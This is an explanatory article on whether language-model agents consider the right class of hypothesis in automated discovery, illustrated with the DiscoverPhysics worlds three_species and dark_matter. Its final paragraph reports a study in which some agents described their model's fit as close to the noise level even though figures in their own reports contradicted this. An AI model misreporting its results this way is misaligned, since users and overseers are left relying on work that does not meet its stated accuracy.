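# Whether language-model agents consider the right class of hypothesis: hidden structure missed in automated scientific discovery

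## Choosing the form of a model before fitting it

Automated scientific discovery is the use of software to do parts of a scientist's work, such as proposing explanations, choosing experiments and fitting equations to the results. Older programs mostly searched for formulas in data that people had already collected and labelled. Many newer systems are agents, which are language models run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running an experiment or fitting an equation, reads the result and chooses again. Such agents can now carry out an inquiry on their own, from the first hypothesis to the last experiment, as *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes.

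A person or program that models a system makes two decisions. The first is which quantities the model contains, which of them are unmeasured, and how they affect one another. This fixes a hypothesis class, a family of models that share a form and differ only in their parameter values. The second is estimation, which means picking the parameter values that best fit the data. For example, "y is proportional to x" is a hypothesis class, and "y = 2x" is one member of it. Engineers speak of selecting a model structure and then estimating its parameters, and physicists call a trial form an *ansatz*, as *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains. Computers have long been good at estimation, but whether agents choose the class well is a newer question. It matters because estimation cannot make up for a bad choice of class.

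### One slope for two kinds of object

Suppose an investigator measures a response y on each of four objects at x = 1, 2 and 3. Objects A and B follow y = x, while C and D follow y = 3x. If the investigator assumes that all four objects behave alike and fits y = bx by least squares, the estimate is b = Σxy / Σx² = 112/56 = 2.

| Objects | Measured y | Predicted by y = 2x | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
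| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | −1, −2, −3 |
| C and D | 3, 6, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | +1, +2, +3 |

A residual is the difference between an observation and the fitted model's prediction. The residuals average exactly zero over all twelve measurements, but they are all negative for objects A and B and all positive for C and D.

The objects here show heterogeneity, meaning that they respond differently, so one parameter value cannot describe them all. The fitted line is a uniform model, which gives every object the same value. It is also misspecified, meaning that no model in its class is correct, whatever the value of b. If nobody recorded each object's kind, then kind is a latent variable, one that affects the data without appearing in it.

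More data does not help. If the investigator draws n objects at random from a large stock, half of each kind, the fitted slope is 1 + 2p, where p is the share of steep objects in the sample. Its standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 objects and 0.01 for 10,000, but the prediction at x = 3 is still off by about 3 for every object. The slope converges to 2, which econometricians call a pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) quotes White's 1982 warning that such an estimate converges to a well-defined limit that may not be the quantity anyone wanted. Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the members of a class and update them as data arrive, have the same problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under a misspecified model, the probability concentrates around the members closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability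 distribution is from another.

A more flexible curve does not help either. The average response at every x is 2x, so no function of x alone, whether a cubic or a large neural network, predicts better than the straight line in squared error. A plot of the residuals against x shows a fan that widens to the right, which is easy to mistake for measurement noise that grows with x. The class of models has to be widened to let the slope depend on the object.

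A held-out test, which checks predictions on experiments not used in the fit, can miss the problem. New objects from the same half-and-half mix give a mean squared error of about 4.7, the same as the training error (the model's error on the data it was fitted to). The model would look as if it generalizes perfectly, and only an investigator who knew that the instrument was far more accurate than that would be suspicious. Testing only steep objects would reveal the fault, because the residuals would average +2.

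### Why the simple class often comes first

Allowing for differences between objects can make predictions worse when the differences are small and there are few measurements of each object. Suppose the two slopes were 1.95 and 2.05, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A separate slope for each object, estimated from its three measurements, would have a standard error of 1/√14, or about 0.27. A shared slope of 2, estimated from many objects, would be off by only 0.05, so it would predict better even though the objects do differ.

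Richer forms also make overfitting more likely, in which a model fits the accidents of its data and therefore predicts worse. Ji and colleagues report a clear example in a simulated ecosystem. An agent revised its model and cut the training error on the same eight experiments by 76%, but the error on held-out tests rose from 0.29 to 126. An error under 0.1 counts as a solution. The revision had replaced a term that limited one population with one that let it grow without limit under conditions that the eight experiments never reached.

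Two forms of model may also imply the same data, in which case neither a larger sample nor a better fitting method can distinguish them. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, calls a question about a mechanism identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. McCormick uses the example of Gregor Mendel's peas. When hybrid plants with round yellow peas breed among themselves, their offspring fall into four visible types in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance yields that ratio, but so does a rule without inheritance, in which shape and colour are two weighted coin flips that each come up dominant three times in four. Counting more offspring of the same cross cannot distinguish the two rules. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can, because Mendel's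 rule then predicts equal shares of the four types, while the coin-flip rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated offspring of the original cross alone, and 60 more on data that included other crosses and a record of which cross produced each plant. Among the networks that predicted about equally well, the average spread in predictions for the hybrid-by-wrinkled-green cross fell from 0.095 to 0.029. The drop is unsurprising, since the second group's training data included that cross, but it illustrates McCormick's case for collecting new kinds of data, on which rival mechanisms predict different results, before turning to more complex models. McCormick argues that scale helps only when the larger dataset adds new conditions or measurements, in reply to the objection that scale alone will solve the problem. McCormick accepts that much useful science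 proceeds on partial evidence, and asks only that people label it as such.

McCormick notes that pooling observations, as the uniform model does, means "declaring certain differences irrelevant so that averaging is meaningful", and that nothing guarantees those differences are irrelevant. McCormick also notes that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption, which picks one mechanism out of the several that fit. Simplicity is therefore a fair reason to try a single slope first, but a poor reason to keep that model.

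Several kinds of evidence should lead an investigator to abandon the current form of model. The most direct is a pattern in the residuals when they are sorted by object, time of measurement, distance or place. Another is error well above the instrument's known noise. A third is parameter estimates that change when the model is fitted to only part of the data. In the example, A and B alone give a slope of 1, while C and D alone give a slope of 3. These checks take little work, but the first can reveal a difference between objects only if the investigator thinks to sort the residuals by object.

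### When the truth is not among the candidates

Comparing several models instead of fitting one works if one of them is true, even if nobody knows which. Statisticians call this case M-closed, and they call the case where the true model is not on the list M-open. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) says that the standard method, which weights each model by its probability given the data, suits the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the same method eventually puts all its weight on the single closest model. If the candidates for the objects above were uniform slopes of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the method would eventually put nearly all its weight on 2. That weight measures how much better 2 does than 1.5 and 2.5, and is not evidence that a single slope exists.

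Large Language Bayes uses a language model to turn an informal description of a problem into many candidate models, then averages them. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) treats this setting as M-open because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates. It proposes stacking, which weights the models so that their combination best predicts data points left out of the fit. Stacking can improve predictions, but it is not designed to recover a true model.

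Mathematical guarantees also depend on which models the language model can propose. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, have a language model write and rewrite simulators, and weight each by how probable it makes the observed data. They prove that an idealized version of this procedure converges on the right distribution over models as the number of candidates grows. The proof assumes that the language model can produce every model with non-zero probability under that distribution. A form that the language model writes once in a million attempts satisfies this assumption, but a search of a few hundred candidates will almost certainly miss it.

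### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice had to choose between classes of hypothesis in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's law of gravity predicted. In the 1820s Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel suggested that gravity might act differently on different bodies. In modern terms this is heterogeneity in the coupling, the number that sets how strongly an entity produces or feels a force. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) recounts that experiments had ruled out this idea by the 1840s. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead kept Newton's law, added an unseen planet, and calculated its position from the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Observers in Berlin found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

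Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the known planets accounts for about 527 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). According to Ni (2005), in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, the data behind Le Verrier's 1859 paper, 397 sightings from Paris and 14 passages of Mercury across the Sun, showed an excess of 38 arcseconds. Later work raised the excess to 43. The history *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that adding the 38 arcseconds made the fit so good that Le Verrier could no longer doubt them. He proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit, and named it Vulcan. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it, and others looked for it at eclipses into the twentieth century, but it does not exist. Attempts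 to adjust Newton's law also failed, and Einstein's general relativity finally explained the excess in 1915.

The near-perfect fit was good evidence for the size of the excess but no evidence for a planet, because a correction of 38 arcseconds fits equally well whatever causes it. An investigator can learn from residuals that the current class of hypothesis is wrong, but residuals alone do not determine which class should replace it. For both Uranus and Mercury, a hidden body and a different law of gravity were plausible explanations.

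Nobody in 1859 had thought of the right answer in Mercury's case. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that this is the usual situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his argument, scientists have repeatedly known only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and later work found radically different ones that the same evidence supported equally well. Ruling out every rival one can think of is therefore weak support for whatever remains. One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin, who held that parents' features directly cause those of their offspring and did not consider that an unseen common cause, the genetic material, might produce both.

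Critics reply that the failures of individual scientists do not show that science as a whole fails, since a community with more people and more time finds what one person overlooks. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) argues that Stanford's answers to this objection are inadequate, and that a sample of theories already overturned was bound to show overlooked rivals. Ruhmkorff nevertheless grants, for the sake of argument, that individuals are unreliable at thinking of alternatives. This narrower point about individuals is the relevant one for an agent working alone on a fixed budget, with no community to correct it.

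### How an agent investigates, and why in simulated worlds

The agent typically proposes a form for the law, runs experiments, fits the parameters, compares predictions with results, revises, and submits a model. A run is one complete investigation of this kind. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the language model.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps of choosing and fitting a model with a test built from simulated particles. In each round, the agent specifies the position, velocity and charge of test particles and the times at which to measure them. The simulator moves the particles under a law hidden from the agent and returns noisy positions and velocities. The agent may write a candidate law as a short program and use a fitting tool to find the best parameter values, so it chooses the form of the law and leaves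 most of the estimation to the tool. When the rounds run out, the agent submits a final program and an explanation in words.

The choice of experiments also depends on the class. A standard strategy is to measure where the leading candidates disagree most, but *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* points out that candidates that all lack the same feature may agree exactly where it lies. With the two-slope objects, an agent deciding between a straight line and a slight curve would measure at large x and would have no reason to measure one object several times.

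Evaluators use simulated systems, or worlds, because they know the hidden rules and can compare the agent's model with them. In real research the true form is usually unknown, and Wiemann and colleagues note that other language models have mostly graded the output of systems that automate whole research papers. A simulation can also follow physics found in no textbook, so an agent can't succeed just by recalling a known law. It can also produce held-out tests on demand, under conditions the agent never tried. *UNSATZ* also fits the true form to data from the experiments the agent chose, which separates a failure to think of the form from a failure to collect the necessary data.

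Many earlier tests gave agents little opportunity to fail in the first way. NewtonBench, as Wiemann and colleagues describe it, alters familiar laws but keeps their general form. In PhysGym, the agent is given the variables and must find how they relate, and Gravity-Bench covers only two orbiting bodies. Ji and colleagues compared a wider set of benchmarks and found that most also supply the variables. An agent can do well on such tests without having to consider whether its model is missing something.

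## Three hidden kinds of particle treated as one

Some worlds in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated particles, require an agent to consider what its model is missing. Wiemann and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026 with 22 worlds and keep 11 private so that the test stays valid. In most of the public worlds, the force is unusual. For example, it may fade exponentially with distance or come with a steady drift in one direction. Two others hide something about the particles. In dark_matter, ten sources of force are invisible to the agent. In three_species, the agent can see every source, but the sources belong to three kinds that are not labeled in the data.

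The agent's opening prompt includes a warning that the laws of physics may differ from our own, but no information about the force law or hidden kinds of particle.

### How the benchmark scores an agent

An agent has up to 16 rounds. In the main runs, the simulator added random noise to the positions it returned, scaled to 5% of the variation in the test particles' paths, and left the velocities exact. The agent's final program may have up to five free parameters, which the evaluators fit to the agent's own data before testing the program.

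The test uses new particles and no noise. The score is the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths. A program that always predicted the average position would score about 1, and a pass requires a score below 0.1. Wiemann and colleagues describe this threshold as 10% error, but the score uses squared distances, so a program can pass with a typical miss of up to √0.1, or about 32%, of the spread in the true positions.

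The agent's written explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it against a human-written rubric for that world. In the yukawa world, where the force fades exponentially, full marks require the agent to identify the fading, estimate its length scale to within about a factor of two, and say what each of the two adjustable particle properties does. An agent that finds a steady attraction but misses the fading gets 4 to 6 points out of 10.

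The second requirement matters because a wrong law can predict well. In the "fractional" world, the model Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. The law's mean squared error was 0.0005, well within the limit. But the true force falls off more slowly with distance, and the explanation scored 0.5.

A Claude model may favour another Claude model when grading it. Wiemann and colleagues reply that the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Claude Opus 4.7's at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 rounds, which a biased judge would be unlikely to do. They accept that this does not rule out bias, and would prefer to average several judges' scores.

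### Scores of the first models and a successor

Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models, giving each five attempts per world. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed 8. The best models with downloadable weights passed two. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have raised their scores.

In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 22 worlds. They used both the benchmark's standard agent and EvoSCM, a scaffold that keeps several rival causal models and revises them after each experiment.

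| Model and scaffold | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, standard | 26.4% | 50.0% | Wiemann and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 21.7% | 36.4% | Wiemann and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 7.3% | 27.3% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, EvoSCM | 56.4% | 63.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 34.8% | 63.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
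| GPT-5.6 Sol, EvoSCM | 43.8% | 72.7% | Zhao and colleagues |

The two groups' results for GPT-5.5 with the standard agent differ by a factor of three on a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues limited each reply to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), which may account for part of the difference. Comparing rows from the same group is safer.

The best result in the table leaves six worlds unsolved, and Zhao and colleagues give no separate score for three_species. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) also used DiscoverPhysics, but only three of its public worlds, which did not include three_species. The detailed evidence on three_species therefore comes from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better on it.

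### Chosen experiments against random ones

To find out whether agents choose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues ran a second version of the test in which the simulator picked the particles' starting conditions at random from a grid. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The models with downloadable weights did about as well with random experiments as with their own, which suggests they made little use of the freedom to choose.

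The two leading models used extra rounds differently. Opus 4.7 improved on every measure as its budget rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead at 2, 4 and 8 rounds. Beyond 4 rounds its prediction error kept falling, but its pass rate and explanation score hardly improved. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its parameters, which would leave the class of hypothesis unchanged.

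The scores on the public worlds fit this reading. GPT-5.5 met the limit on prediction error in 35 of 55 runs there, and Opus 4.7 did so in 25. Across the whole benchmark, however, Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher average explanation score, 0.61 against 0.59.

Even well-chosen experiments can fail to reveal a feature that is missing from all the agent's candidate laws. Suppose an agent assumes all sources are alike and is testing whether their pull falls off as 1/r or 1/r². It would sensibly release probes at a range of distances from the whole group, but the results would reveal little about differences between sources.

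### Thirty particles that look alike

The three_species world is two-dimensional and contains 30 fixed particles and five moving probes. The agent controls only each probe's starting position and velocity and the times at which to measure it. The fixed particles exert a force on the probes, but the probes exert no force on anything.

Each fixed particle has a hidden coupling of +1, +3 or −2. Particles with a coupling of +1 or +3 attract the probes, the +3 kind three times as strongly, and those with −2 repel them. Bessel wrongly proposed this sort of difference for gravity in the 1820s. The fixed particles never move, so an agent can learn their kinds only from the paths of the probes.

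Wiemann and colleagues do not give the force formula for this world, but according to the judge's notes on one submission, its field is a static Laplacian one. In the benchmark's simplest world with such a field, a source of strength q pulls with a force of q/(2πr) at distance r. The force falls as 1/r rather than 1/r² because in two dimensions a source's influence spreads over a circle, whose circumference is 2πr, instead of over a sphere. The illustrative calculations below, which do not come from Wiemann and colleagues, assume this formula and a probe that accelerates by one unit per unit of force.

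### Far away, one shared coupling is nearly right

If there are ten particles of each kind, the couplings add up to 10 × (1 + 3 − 2) = 20, and their average is 20/30 = 2/3. These counts are also an assumption, because Wiemann and colleagues do not give them.

From far away, all 30 particles lie in nearly the same direction and at nearly the same distance R, so their combined pull is close to 20/(2πR), or about 0.064 at R = 50. A model that gives every particle a coupling of 2/3 predicts the same pull, 30 × (2/3)/(2πR). An agent that fitted one shared coupling to distant probes would therefore get small residuals and a stable estimate. It would also find the correct 1/r dependence on distance, which would seem to further confirm the model.

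The match is imperfect because strong attractors may, by chance, lie mostly on one side of the group. If the kinds are scattered at random, the mismatch is typically about 0.56a/R of the total pull, where a is the typical distance of a particle from the group's centre. The mismatch is about 6% at R = 10a and under 1% at R = 100a. It appears as a slight sideways pull, which an agent could mistake for noise or for a small error in locating the group's centre.

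Habit favours the uniform model as well. In Newton's law of gravity every mass attracts, and the same constant applies to all of them.

### Close to one particle, it has the wrong sign

When a probe is released at rest at r = 0.5 from a particle that is well away from the others, 2πr equals π, so the force is the coupling divided by π.

| Coupling of the nearby particle | True force at r = 0.5 | Uniform model's prediction |
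|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.32, attraction | 0.21, attraction |
| +3 | 0.95, attraction | 0.21, attraction |
| −2 | 0.64, repulsion | 0.21, attraction |

Near a particle of coupling −2, the uniform model predicts that the probe will fall inward, but it accelerates outward three times as fast. No other value of the shared coupling corrects this, because a positive value is wrong near the repelling particles and a negative value is wrong near the others.

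Releasing a probe close to a single isolated source would have settled the question. Wiemann and colleagues note that this would have measured the source's coupling directly, and that neither model ever did it.

The agent would have needed only six experiments to cover all 30 sources. Probes exert no force, so it could release all five at once, each beside a different source, without their disturbing one another. Measurement noise should not have been a serious obstacle, because the velocities in the main runs were exact. After 0.1 time units, a probe beside a −2 particle would be moving away at about 0.06, and the agent could read the sign from that. In a separate test on the world called ether, Opus 4.7 kept high explanation scores even with 50% noise on both positions and velocities.

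The other 29 particles also act on the probe, and in a crowded region their combined effect could be as large as that of the nearest source. If two probes are placed on opposite sides of the source, it pushes or pulls them in opposite directions, while the more distant particles affect both in nearly the same way. Half the difference between the two accelerations is therefore close to the source's own contribution.

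### What the ten runs did

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts at three_species, and all ten failed the prediction test. Every submitted program gave all the fixed particles the same coupling. The test allows a typical error of about a third of the spread in the true positions, so this uniform model was far from adequate. An agent could have found the fault by setting aside a few of its own experiments, especially some with probes passing close to the sources, and checking its predictions against them. In the two-slope example, by contrast, an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the fault.

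GPT-5.5 had a warning of this kind during one investigation. Four fits in a row stalled at a loss (the quantity the fitting tool tries to minimise) of about 13, but GPT-5.5 did not then try another class of law. If the loss is a mean squared distance, the fitted laws' predictions were off by about 3.6 units of length.

A fit can stall even when the class of hypothesis is right. The search for the best parameters may have got stuck, or a probe may have passed so close to a source that a tiny early error in its path grew large. The agent could have checked for the second problem by fitting only the part of each path before any close pass. A correct law would then fit to within the noise, but a uniform model would still fail for probes that started near individual sources.

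Opus 4.7 came closer to the answer. In one run it noticed that the probes' motion was lopsided along the vertical axis, built a linear model of the effect, and then dismissed it. Wiemann and colleagues also report that two runs derived separate couplings for each particle from the data, then discarded them as overfitting.

The worry about overfitting had some basis, because data from distant probes hardly constrain 30 separate couplings. A stronger source can offset a weaker neighbour with little effect on the total pull. But the agent could still run experiments, so it did not have to choose between the two models using only the data it had. It could have taken readings close to the sources to see whether the estimated couplings clustered around three values, as expected with three real kinds of particle, or scattered without pattern, which overfitting would probably produce.

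Wiemann and colleagues cite three_species as an example of agents failing to consider the right kind of law. That describes the runs that never moved beyond a shared coupling better than it describes the runs that derived separate couplings, which found the right class, or something close to it, and then rejected it.

The evidence is limited in two ways. First, Wiemann and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to summarise the failed runs and classify their causes, so one of the tested models was describing its own mistakes. The shared coupling is visible in the submitted programs, but explaining why an agent rejected an idea takes more interpretation. Wiemann and colleagues have released the output for every run so that others can check it. Second, all ten runs used the same world. According to Chandra and colleagues, a new random seed in DiscoverPhysics changes only the noise, and the hidden law stays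 fixed. Ten failures out of ten are strong evidence that these two models could not solve this world with this scaffold, but weak evidence about how often agents overlook differences between entities in general.

Weaker models could do worse than treat all the particles as one kind. Qwen3-235B proposed that the probes were moving in a swirling background field and that the particles exerted no force on them. This explanation scored zero, and the evaluators could not score the model's predictions because its program returned positions for only the five probes instead of all 35 particles.

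### Whether the five-parameter limit explains the failures

Another possible explanation is that the benchmark allows a submitted law at most five fitted parameters, while three_species has 30 couplings. If this limit made the true law impossible to submit, a shared coupling would be a sensible compromise, and we could learn little about the agents from the ten failures.

The published submissions show that the rules are looser than this. Wiemann and colleagues print a GPT-5.5 law that passed in the oscillator world, where the force changes direction over time. The program hard-codes the rate of that change instead of fitting it. Programs can also treat particles differently based on their place in the list of positions. An Opus 4.7 law that passed in the hubble world treats the first particle in the list as the only source of force, and a GPT-5.5 submission for dark_matter separates the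 last five particles, the probes, from the rest.

Together these two devices would have been enough for a correct submission. An agent could have written all 30 couplings into its program as fixed numbers, in the order of the list. Or it could have written in only each particle's kind and fitted the three couplings as parameters, which would have left two parameters for the strength and shape of the force. This is an inference from the published programs. Wiemann and colleagues do not discuss what a correct submission for three_species would look like.

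The inference depends on the fixed particles keeping their positions, or at least their order in the list, in the held-out tests. That seems likely, because otherwise no submission could identify which particles repel. The program receives only positions, velocities and a duration, with no label for kind, so it can recognise a −2 particle only by its position or its place in the list.

The five-parameter limit could still have made the right class harder to reach. The evaluators fit final submissions with the same tool agents use during a run. If the limit also applies during the run, an agent could not fit 30 couplings at once, and would have to fit them in batches or work them out from probes released near each source. Trying every assignment of kinds would be impractical, since there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, ways to sort 30 particles into three kinds. An agent might also take the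 limit as a hint that the true law is simple. Running the same world with a higher limit would measure how much these effects matter.

The limit may have contributed to the failures, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. It does not apply to the written explanation, where an agent could say that the particles differ even if it could not express this in a program. It also does not explain the choice of experiments, since releasing a probe beside a source uses no parameters.

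Ji and colleagues admit a world to UNSATZ only if its true program, fitted to experiments within an agent's budget, passes the hidden tests. Wiemann and colleagues describe no such check for three_species, so the argument that an agent could have solved it depends on the size of the forces near each source and on what other submissions could express.

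## Ten invisible sources explained away

In three_species, the agent could see every particle that exerted a force, but in dark_matter, another public world of DiscoverPhysics, a third of these sources are missing from its data. The simulator reports on 25 of the world's 35 particles: 20 visible ones and five probes. The other ten are hidden sources. As in three_species, the agent controls only the probes, which exert no force.

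According to Wiemann and colleagues, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden sources in any run. Both explained the extra pull with what they already had, although detecting unseen matter by its pull is standard astronomy and the idea was almost certainly familiar to both models.

### A stronger pull from the visible particles

Opus 4.7 kept the visible particles as the only sources and raised their coupling until the pull far from the group was correct. The following calculation, which is not from Wiemann and colleagues, illustrates why this works at a distance. It uses the same force as the three_species example, q/(2πr), and assumes that all 30 sources have strength 1 and that the hidden ones are scattered among the visible ones. The last two rows of the table count only the nearest source.

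| Position of the probe | True pull | Model: visible particles at strength 1 | Model: visible particles at strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the centre of the group | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 from a visible particle | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 from a hidden source | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the strength by half makes 20 sources pull as hard as 30, so the adjusted model's fit is excellent far from the sources. But it overstates the pull by half close to a visible particle and predicts almost no pull close to a hidden source.

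One probe released beside a visible particle would therefore have exposed the problem, because it would have given a strength of 1 where the distant probes gave 1.5. That mismatch alone would not have proved that hidden sources exist, because a force that falls off slightly more slowly than 1/r, as 1/r^0.91, would also fit both readings. Such a force gains a factor of 1.5 relative to 1/r between r = 0.5 and r = 50. An agent with only these readings would face the same kind of choice as the astronomers, who had to decide between an unseen planet and a different law of gravity.

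The direction of the pull on probes can distinguish a hidden source from an altered force law. Under an altered law, every pull still points toward visible particles, while a hidden source attracts probes toward a spot where the agent can see nothing.

### A smooth trap in place of point sources

GPT-5.5 abandoned the picture of point sources, or diluted it. Some of its laws used a central harmonic trap, a pull toward the centre that grows in proportion to distance, as a spring's does. Others prescribed orbits for the visible particles. The submission that Wiemann and colleagues print does both. Its visible particles swing around the centre on fixed sinusoidal paths, completing a cycle about every 25 time units, and each probe has the acceleration

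a = −kx + G Σ dᵢ / (|dᵢ|² + ε²)^(β/2)

where x is the probe's position relative to the centre and dᵢ is the displacement from the probe to visible particle i. The program uses all five of the fitted parameters that the benchmark allows.

| Parameter | What it sets | Starting value | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | Frequency of the visible particles' motion | 0.255 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| k | Stiffness of the central trap | 0.0846 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
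| G | Strength of each visible particle | 0.387 | −5 to 5 |
| ε | Softening, which keeps the force finite at close range | 0.21 | 0.01 to 3 |
| β | How fast the attraction fades with distance | 2.25 | 0.8 to 4.5 |

Well beyond the softening distance, the attraction falls as 1/r^(β−1), or 1/r^1.25 at the starting value. With β = 2 and k = 0, both within the allowed ranges, the formula gives a 1/r pull from each visible particle, which is the right form for those 20 sources. But no setting of the five parameters creates a source at an empty point away from the centre.

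The trap is a better guess than it may look. Suppose N sources of strength q are spread evenly over a disc of radius D. At a distance r from the centre, inside the disc, the sources nearer the centre have a combined strength of Nq(r/D)², so the pull is Nqr/(2πD²), which is exactly a spring law. Ten hidden sources would therefore look roughly like a trap with positive k if they were spread evenly. The trap also replaces ten positions with one number, whereas a single hidden source needs two coordinates and a strength. As in three_species, an agent could write the missing numbers in as constants, but it would first have to suspect that there were positions to find.

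Smearing fails close to each hidden source, where the real pull is strong and points toward that source. It also fails outside the disc, where the real pull weakens with distance while the trap's keeps growing. At twice the disc's radius, the trap's pull is four times the real one.

The submission did badly on the held-out tests. Its mean squared error for the probes was 16.8 in one test and 26.9 in the other, an average of 21.8, or a typical miss of 4.7 units of length. The worst error was 147.8, or about 12 units. The explanation scored 0.2 out of 1. The judge credited it for saying that probes exert no force, but noted that GPT-5.5 had missed both the two-dimensional force law and the hidden sources.

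### Where to put the probes

An agent that suspected a hidden source could search for it by measuring the force around a circle that contains no visible particles. By a form of Gauss's law for 1/r forces in two dimensions, the average inward pull around the circle, multiplied by its circumference, equals the total strength of the sources inside. Sources outside the circle contribute nothing to the average.

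Five probes give a good approximation if the agent spaces them evenly around a ring. They measure the strength of a source within half a radius of the ring's centre to within about 3%. A source more than two radii from the centre adds an error of at most about 3% of its own strength. The reading for a ring around a truly empty patch should therefore be close to zero, and a reading near 1 would mean that the patch contains one hidden source of unit strength.

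To locate the invisible source exactly, the agent can subtract the visible particles' predicted pull from each measured acceleration. The remainder points toward the source. Suppose it is (0.032, 0.064) for a probe at (0, 0) and (−0.040, 0.040) for a probe at (3, 0). The lines from the probes in these directions have slopes of 2 and −1 and cross at (1, 2). The first probe is 2.24 from that point and its remainder has magnitude 0.071, so the source's strength is 2π × 2.24 × 0.071, or about 1.

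A third probe at (0, 3) tests the result. Its remainder should be (0.080, −0.080), which also points at (1, 2). If the third line misses the crossing, more than one hidden source is probably acting, and the agent should move its probes closer together and try again. After placing one source, the agent can add it to the model and repeat the search with what is left over.

Each of the ten hidden sources has two unknown coordinates and an unknown strength, which makes 30 unknowns in total. Five probes give ten components of acceleration per experiment, so an agent would need at least three experiments, and in practice more, because distant sources are hard to tell apart. The visible particles move in GPT-5.5's program, and if the hidden ones move too, the agent would also have to work out their paths to predict the probes for long.

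### An acceleration 6.7 times too large

One Opus 4.7 run found strong evidence of a missing source. The agent measured a close-range acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could account for. It attributed the excess to measurement noise and to chaotic close encounters, in which tiny differences in a probe's path grow large.

A hidden source would easily explain such a reading. If the visible particles pull on a probe with a force of 0.1, a hidden source of strength 1, 0.28 away in the same direction, supplies the other 0.57. Raising the visible coupling, which worked for the distant probes, can't also explain this reading. The coupling would have to be 6.7, which in the 30-source example would make the distant pull about 4.5 times too strong.

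Noise would still be a reasonable explanation if the agent had calculated the acceleration from a position measured soon after release. A probe that starts from rest moves ½at² in time t, so an error of σ in its position becomes an error of 2σ/t² in its acceleration. With σ = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the error is 0.8, which is larger than the acceleration in the example. But velocities had no noise in the main runs, so the agent could have avoided this error by estimating the acceleration from the change in velocity.

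Chaos would be a fair explanation if the probe had already passed near a visible particle. Under a 1/r force, a probe 0.1 from a particle accelerates 6.7 times as hard as predicted if the model places it 0.67 away. Neither explanation works for a probe that starts at rest from a known point if the agent reads its velocity before it has moved far.

Two kinds of repeat would separate the possibilities:

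- The agent releases the probe from exactly the same point several times. Noise changes from one repeat to the next, and averaging 16 repeats cuts it to a quarter. Chaos adds no scatter, because a deterministic simulator returns the same true path from the same start.
- The agent then shifts the starting point slightly. A chaotic path ends up somewhere quite different. The early acceleration near a hidden source changes only a little, and it keeps pointing at the same spot.

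Opus 4.7 was capable of this kind of reasoning. In a run on the ether world with 50% noise, it noticed that two identical experiments gave very different positions and listed noise and chaos as possible causes. It then looked at velocities soon after release and considered averaging repeated runs. But in dark_matter it dismissed the anomaly. Wiemann and colleagues do not say where the probe was or how the agent estimated its acceleration, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable that was.

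Agents have also explained away large errors in tasks that stated the noise level. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) examines agents that build models in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. In 39 cases, an agent delivered a model whose error on its own fitting data exceeded the stated noise, typically by a factor of 3.6. In 23 of these cases, the agent acknowledged in its report the excess or a limitation in the model's structure. Agents often blamed the noise or the library of permitted models. In ten other cases, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although figures in its own report contradicted this. Lack of ability does not fully explain these results, since every language model involved had reached the noise level on another task.

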